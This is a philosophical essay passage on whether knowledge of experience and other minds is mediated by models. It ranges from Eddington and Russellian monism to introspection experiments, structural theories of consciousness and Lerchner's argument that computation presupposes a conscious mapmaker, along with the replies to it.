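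Kirchhoff can answer this objection, because a person may do something that no part of the person does. People walk to the shops, for example, though none of their cells does. So Anna could think about Paris although none of her neurons represents it. Kirchhoff would have to explain how, since he rejects realism about mental representations as well as about computation in neurons. He says in his exchange with Drayson that the meaning of a model depends on practical use. He could hold that thoughts, too, are about things because of what people do, such as buying a ticket to Paris and objecting if the train goes elsewhere. Representation would then be a real feature of people's behaviour, and neuroscientists would be wrong to look for it in single cells.

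The circularity counts against the sweeping version of the universal claim, which holds that every case of one thing being about another is merely a feature of some model. Someone who is part of the world has to build the model and mean something by it. But the circularity doesn't show that neurons represent anything.

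## What follows for knowledge of experience and of other minds

Someone who accepts most of the universal claim may still want to make an exception for experience, as the one thing that anyone knows without a model. People seem to know their own toothaches directly, whereas a physicist learns about two merging black holes through models.

Biologists needed hardly any modelling to count the chromosomes in a cell, so experience is not the one thing we can know without much modelling. But it may still be special. *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026) describes experience as first-personal and ordinary science as third-personal, which makes it hard to see how science could explain why thinking comes with experience. David Chalmers calls this the hard problem of consciousness.

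### What pointer readings leave out

The British astronomer Arthur Eddington considered an examination question in *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928). An elephant slides down a grassy hillside, and a student has to work out how long it takes. The student replaces the elephant with a mass of two tons, the hillside with a slope of 60 degrees and the turf with a coefficient of friction, μ. The acceleration is then

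g(sin 60° − μ cos 60°).

If μ is 0.3 (an invented value), the acceleration is 7.0 metres per second squared, and the elephant slides down a 50-metre slope in about 3.8 seconds. Even its two-ton mass doesn't affect the result, so a lighter elephant would slide just as fast.

Eddington called such numbers pointer readings, since people get them from the scales of instruments. He thought that physics consists of these readings and the equations connecting them, and that it leaves open what lies behind them. A physiologist could take readings from Eddington's brain, but Eddington also knew something of what lay behind those readings, because he experienced his own thoughts and feelings. He suggested that whatever lies behind the other readings may be like mind.

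Russell held a similar view in *The Analysis of Matter*, the book whose account of structure Newman attacked. He thought that perceptions are events in the brain, so that in having them people meet a few physical events as they are in themselves. The argument that later philosophers took from the two men runs roughly as follows:

1. Physics describes only how things are related and what they do.
2. Whatever has these relations must also be something in itself.
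3. In experience, people meet a part of the world as it is in itself.
4. So experience gives people some knowledge of the physical world that physics can't give.

Grover Maxwell revived this argument in the 1970s, and philosophers now call the resulting family of views Russellian monism. Physicists know nothing about the inner nature of matter that rules out experience, and in 2006 Galen Strawson argued that the most reasonable guess is that all matter involves some. The main difficulty for this view is explaining how countless tiny experiences could add up to one person's headache. William James raised this problem in 1890. If twelve men each think of one word of a sentence, he argued, nobody thinks of the whole sentence, however closely they stand together.

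The first premise is false if it means that physicists know only structure in Newman's sense, because they also know definite relations, such as one event causing another. But this objection doesn't rule out a weaker version. Physicists know mass by what it does, and we can fairly ask whether there is anything more to it.

The third premise matters most here, and it is easy to read too much into it. Russell distinguished acquaintance with a thing from knowledge of truths about it. A toothache isn't true or false, so having one isn't the same as knowing that a claim is true. "My tooth hurts" is a claim, and a person must have learned what "hurts" means to make it. But applying a word is not using a model in the narrow sense, because nobody is studying a stand-in for the toothache. The claim seems to involve no intermediate object and perhaps no inference, so it is about as direct as a claim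 can be.

### Introspection as a model

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, thinks this directness is an illusion. A brain constantly boosts some signals at the expense of others, which neuroscientists call attention. The brain uses a rough model of an arm to control it, and Graziano proposes that it also keeps a rough model of its own attention. This model leaves out the neurons and the competing signals. It presents attention as a kind of inner grasp of things, and when people use it to describe themselves, they report an awareness that seems to have no physical make-up.

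Graziano illustrates this with a psychiatric patient who was sure he had a squirrel in his head. To explain the case, a psychologist needs to find out how the man came to believe in the squirrel, not how a squirrel got in. Graziano wants to treat belief in an immaterial awareness the same way.

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues in *Being No One* (2003) that people also have a model of themselves and, because they can't tell that it is a model, take themselves to be in direct contact with a self. One of his illustrations is an experiment in which a researcher hides a person's hand, puts a rubber hand in view and strokes both with brushes at the same time. Many people then feel the touch on the rubber hand and feel as if the hand were their own.

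If Graziano and Metzinger are right, the mediation reading holds for introspection. But people who introspect may still be talking about more than a model. Attention is a real process in the brain, and on Graziano's theory reports of awareness are distorted reports of that process. The squirrel comparison is therefore slightly misleading, because the patient had nothing in his head that resembled a squirrel.

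A harder question is whether people could be wrong that they are in pain at all. John Searle argued that they could not, because with pain there is no difference between how things seem and how they are. A straight stick can look bent in water, but if it seems to you that you are in agony, you are. Illusionist philosophers such as Keith Frankish reply that "it seems to you" means only that your brain represents you as being in agony, and a representation can be false. The dispute depends on whether seeming to hurt is anything more than representing oneself as hurting, and each side tends to find its own answer obvious. Searle's answer is more plausible for strong pain. We normally show that someone is under an illusion by explaining why things appear to them as they do, but here the appearance is what troubled them in the first place.

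### Choosing one face and defending the other

Experiments can show how reliable people are about less dramatic matters. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues in Sweden showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

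The trick gave 354 usable trials. People noticed the swap at once in 46 of them, or 13 per cent. Counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something brings the figure to only 26 per cent. The rest explained a choice they hadn't made. One participant said "I like earrings!" although the woman in the photograph they had chosen wore none. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said in a later interview that they would notice such a swap.

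These people were wrong about which face they had picked and why. They may still have been right about their experience at that moment, since someone looking at the second photograph may well have found the face attractive. Those who mentioned the earrings were mistaken about what had caused an earlier choice. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued in 1977 that people often explain their own behaviour much as they would explain a stranger's, from general ideas about what makes people do things. Such explanations do seem to rely on a model, which is sometimes a bad one.

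Mistakes about experience itself are harder to demonstrate, but a playing-card test popularised by Daniel Dennett comes close. Many people think they see the whole scene in front of them in colour and detail. If they stare straight ahead while someone brings a card in from the side, they soon notice movement but can't name the card's colour or suit until it is nearly in front of them. They seem to have been wrong about the edges of their visual experience. It could also be that the experience was detailed all along and they couldn't report the details. Eric Schwitzgebel, who has collected many such cases, concludes that people are poor judges even of their current experience.

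That is a good reason to distrust detailed descriptions of experience, including philosophers', but a much weaker reason to distrust someone who says their hand hurts just after shutting it in a car door.

### The structure of colour

Because people's descriptions of their own experiences are unreliable in detail, some researchers prefer to study how experiences relate to each other. For example, people agree fairly well that orange looks like something between red and yellow. A bolder theory would identify the experience of colour with this structure of relations, so any system whose states had the same structure would see colours.

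Newman's objection applies fully to the bolder theory. Some relation puts one of any three brain states between the other two, but the same is true of any three stones, so if structure alone were enough for experience, the stones would see colours. Johannes Kleiner argues in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* that this problem threatens structural theories of consciousness in general, but doesn't arise if theorists define the structure of an experience in the right way. In work with Tim Ludwig, Kleiner requires, roughly, that a mathematical structure correspond to something in the experience itself that changes when the structure does.

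In the colour example, the relation would then be the one people experience when two colours look alike to them. The three stones don't have that relation, so the theory is no longer trivial. But to understand the theory, we need to know what it is for colours to look alike, and this isn't knowledge of structure alone. The physicist also had to go beyond structure, by specifying that one event causes another.

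Even a definite relation can leave something out. Orange lies between red and yellow, and it still does if we swap them. Two of the six ways to match the three colours with themselves preserve this structure, so it doesn't settle which end is red. The relations among all the colours people can see are less symmetrical and rule out most such swaps, but they still give only red's place among the colours. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019), Kleiner's earlier framework, starts from the asymmetry between people's access to their own experience and other people's access to it, and derives a gap between felt qualities and natural science.

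The best-known structural theory, integrated information theory, avoids the problem of the stones in another way. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) describe the theory as identifying experience with a structure of causes and effects that a system has on itself. This is a definite claim about the system that could be false.

### Whether Anna's pain is a fact

People can learn about anyone else's experience only through behaviour, speech and instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* discusses the view that people understand each other by means of a theory, with "belief" and "desire" among its theoretical terms. In the 1980s Paul Churchland argued that if everyday psychology is a theory, it may be false, and beliefs may turn out not to exist, just as caloric and phlogiston did.

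Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, suggests that people's everyday skill is more like a scientist's skill with a model. They can work out what someone with certain beliefs and desires would do, much as Volterra could for his two populations, without deciding how closely the real person resembles the model. One user may think that beliefs are sentences stored in the brain, and another may talk of beliefs only to predict what people will do, but they can still agree about what Anna will do next. On this account, Churchland's threat largely disappears, because using a model doesn't commit people to definite claims about brains that neuroscientists could refute.

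Dennett gave beliefs a firmer status in *Real Patterns* (1991). He imagined a frame of 900 dots arranged in alternating black and white squares, like a bar code, with some of the dots flipped at random. Listing every dot takes 900 binary digits. If only one per cent of the dots are wrong, we can give the rule for the squares and list the nine exceptions at ten digits each, for a total of about 90 digits plus the rule. If a quarter are wrong, listing the exceptions takes more digits than listing the dots, but a cleverer code needs only about 730. If half are wrong, no code can be expected to be shorter than the full list. For Dennett, a pattern is real if the data can be described in fewer digits than the full list, whether or not anybody has found such a description.

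"Anna believes that her train leaves at nine" briefly describes much of what Anna will do this morning. The description has exceptions, and another observer might prefer a more complicated one with fewer exceptions. Dennett accepted that, in such cases, there may be no further fact that settles which beliefs Anna really has.

Neither proposal makes Anna's pain any less a fact. Someone who uses the word "pain" only to predict what Anna will do takes no position on whether anything hurts. On Dennett's view, a pattern exists before anyone notices it, so even a pain that was only a pattern would not depend on an observer. Dennett was sceptical about the ordinary idea of pain, which he thought inconsistent, but he needed separate arguments for that.

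Into the 1980s, many doctors operated on newborn babies with little pain relief, partly because they thought babies' nervous systems were too immature for pain. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and two colleagues published a trial with 16 premature babies who needed an operation on a blood vessel near the heart. All of them received nitrous oxide and a drug that prevents movement, and eight also received fentanyl, a strong painkiller. The eight without fentanyl released far more stress hormones and had more complications afterwards.

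The doctors had to infer what the babies felt from their hormones, using some model of how pain affects a body. Many doctors changed their model of newborn babies as such evidence accumulated. But if "this baby is in pain" were only about the doctors' model, it would have become true of babies when the doctors changed their minds. What earlier babies felt on the operating table did not depend on what doctors believed. People do learn of each other's pain through models, as the mediation reading says, but the substitution reading is badly wrong to treat those models as all they know about.

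### Computation and the mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has used the difference between map and territory to draw a conclusion about which things can have experiences. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, attacks computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for experience, whatever the hardware. The argument has four main steps:

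1. A physical system computes only under a mapping from its physical states to symbols.
2. Physics doesn't supply this mapping.
3. Only an agent who already has experiences, the "mapmaker", can supply it.
4. So computation presupposes experience and can't produce it.

For the second step, Lerchner distinguishes a transistor's physical state from the symbol assigned to it, which people often confuse. A transistor may settle at about five volts, but treating every voltage near five as the symbol "1" is a further act, which Lerchner calls alphabetization. The same sequence of voltages could be a melody, that melody backwards or a stream of share prices, and the voltages alone don't determine which. For the third step, Lerchner holds that an organism extracts a concept such as red from many experiences of red. On this account, physics comes first, then experience, then concepts and finally computation,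 so people have the order wrong when they expect physics to give rise to computation and computation to experience. Lerchner allows that a machine could be conscious, but only because of its physical makeup, not its program.

Much of this comes from Searle. In 1980 he imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sits in a room and follows rules for answering Chinese questions with Chinese characters. The answers may be excellent, but the person understands none of them, and Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. He added that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to "leave us all drenched". Lerchner's version is that a computer simulating photosynthesis makes no glucose.

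A simulation doesn't produce a rainstorm or glucose, but it can produce some other things. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator gives correct sums, and one that simulates a chess player can beat you at chess. As Ma and Kanai point out, making glucose requires particular chemistry, and the two sides disagree about whether producing experience does too.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, came to Lerchner's defence. They trace the argument back to Korzybski as well as to Searle, and illustrate it with a simple electronic gate:

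| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts |
| 0 volts | 5 volts | 0 volts |
| 5 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts |
| 5 volts | 5 volts | 5 volts |

A logic gate that outputs five volts when both inputs are five volts, and zero volts otherwise, computes "and" if five volts means "true". If zero volts means "true", the same gate computes "or", because its output is true when at least one input is. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that what a system computes always depends on how an observer interprets its physical states.

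They also think that consciousness depends on metabolism, because a living thing keeps producing its own parts and has something at stake in staying alive. Their test for whether a system has experiences is whether it is the relevant physical process or merely represents it.

### The same argument applied to physics

One way to test Lerchner's argument is to apply it to physics. If every scientific description is a model, as the universal claim holds, then descriptions of voltages, membranes and metabolism are models too, and people with experiences made all of them. If that showed that the thing described can't produce experience, metabolism couldn't produce it either. If it doesn't show that, being a model can't by itself distinguish computation from metabolism.

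Lerchner writes that expecting an algorithm to produce experience is like "expecting the mathematical formula of gravity to physically exert weight". The formula has no weight, but the earth still pulls on objects. Likewise, a program written on paper does nothing, but whether a machine running it produces experience remains an open question. Nobody could write down the theory of gravity without having experiences, but things fell for billions of years before anyone wrote it down.

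Lerchner takes the territory to be continuous physics, but continuity is itself part of a mathematical description. The physicist David Mermin warned in Physics Today that recording distances with instruments doesn't make "the continuum of ideal points we use to represent such data" real. Space may be continuous, but Lerchner can't take that as given while treating every division into states as a mapmaker's work.

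Lerchner's best reply is that a label such as "1" has no effect on anything, whereas five volts will open a gate whatever anyone calls it. This is right, and it applies to the melody and to the words "and" and "or". But the gate also has features that no relabelling changes. In the table, one of the four rows has a different output from the other three. Swapping "true" and "false" on any or all of the wires therefore always gives a function that is true in one row or in three. Depending on the labels, the gate can be said to compute "and" or "or", but not "exclusive or", which is true in two rows.

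Ma and Kanai make a closely related objection. They grant that anyone who describes a system has to choose its boundary and its variables, but call this a drawback "shared by every scientific account". They think the important question is whether a choice can turn out to be wrong. Labeling the same voltages differently doesn't change any predictions, so no experiment can show that a label is mistaken. But people who divide a circuit in different places may predict different effects from changing a voltage, and an experiment can then show that one of them is wrong. How a device would respond to inputs it never received matters too, as it did in telling a calculator from a rock. Ma and Kanai conclude that Lerchner refutes only the view that experience depends on labels. They add that causal organization is at most necessary for experience, so their reply doesn't show that any computer has experiences.

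Lerchner anticipates part of this and holds that identifying a physical state as a "readout" or a "hidden state" already involves an alphabet. But by that standard, so does identifying something as a cell membrane. Lerchner could reserve the word "computation" for the manipulation of labelled symbols, and the argument would then be sound against anyone who thinks labels produce experience. But functionalists could keep their view by restating it in terms of causal organization.

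Bishop and Nasuto reply to this restatement that each particular circuit is concrete, but "the right causal organization" is an abstract type that many different systems could share, so a mapmaker still has to decide which systems belong to it. "Storm" is also a type, and people decided what to count as one, but a particular storm can still sink a ship. "Self-producing metabolism" is a type as well. Bishop and Nasuto say that they identify each instance of consciousness with a particular physical process, rather than one type with another. But to say which systems could be conscious, they have to say what kind of process is required.

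They also rely on a mathematical result to separate life from mechanism. The biologist Robert Rosen described organisms as networks in which every component is produced by others in the network, and Aloisius Louie later argued formally that such closure is all or nothing, so gradually adding mechanical parts cannot achieve it. This may be true of the networks in the mathematics, but biologists would have to test the claim that a living cell is such a network, which is the kind of claim Giere called a theoretical hypothesis. It is odd to treat a feature of a mathematical model as a proven feature of living things in an argument that began with the warning that the map is not the territory. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho also argued in 2006 that Rosen's central proof is mistaken.

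None of this shows that computation can produce experience. Bishop and Nasuto may be right that two systems could have the same causal organization while only the living one feels anything, but that claim is about cells and circuits and needs evidence about them. As evidence, they cite a robot controlled by a culture of living rat neurons, which showed no sign of understanding or of caring what happened to it. They infer that living tissue is not enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. The robot is weak evidence about experience, because nobody knows what a dish of neurons would do differently if it felt something.
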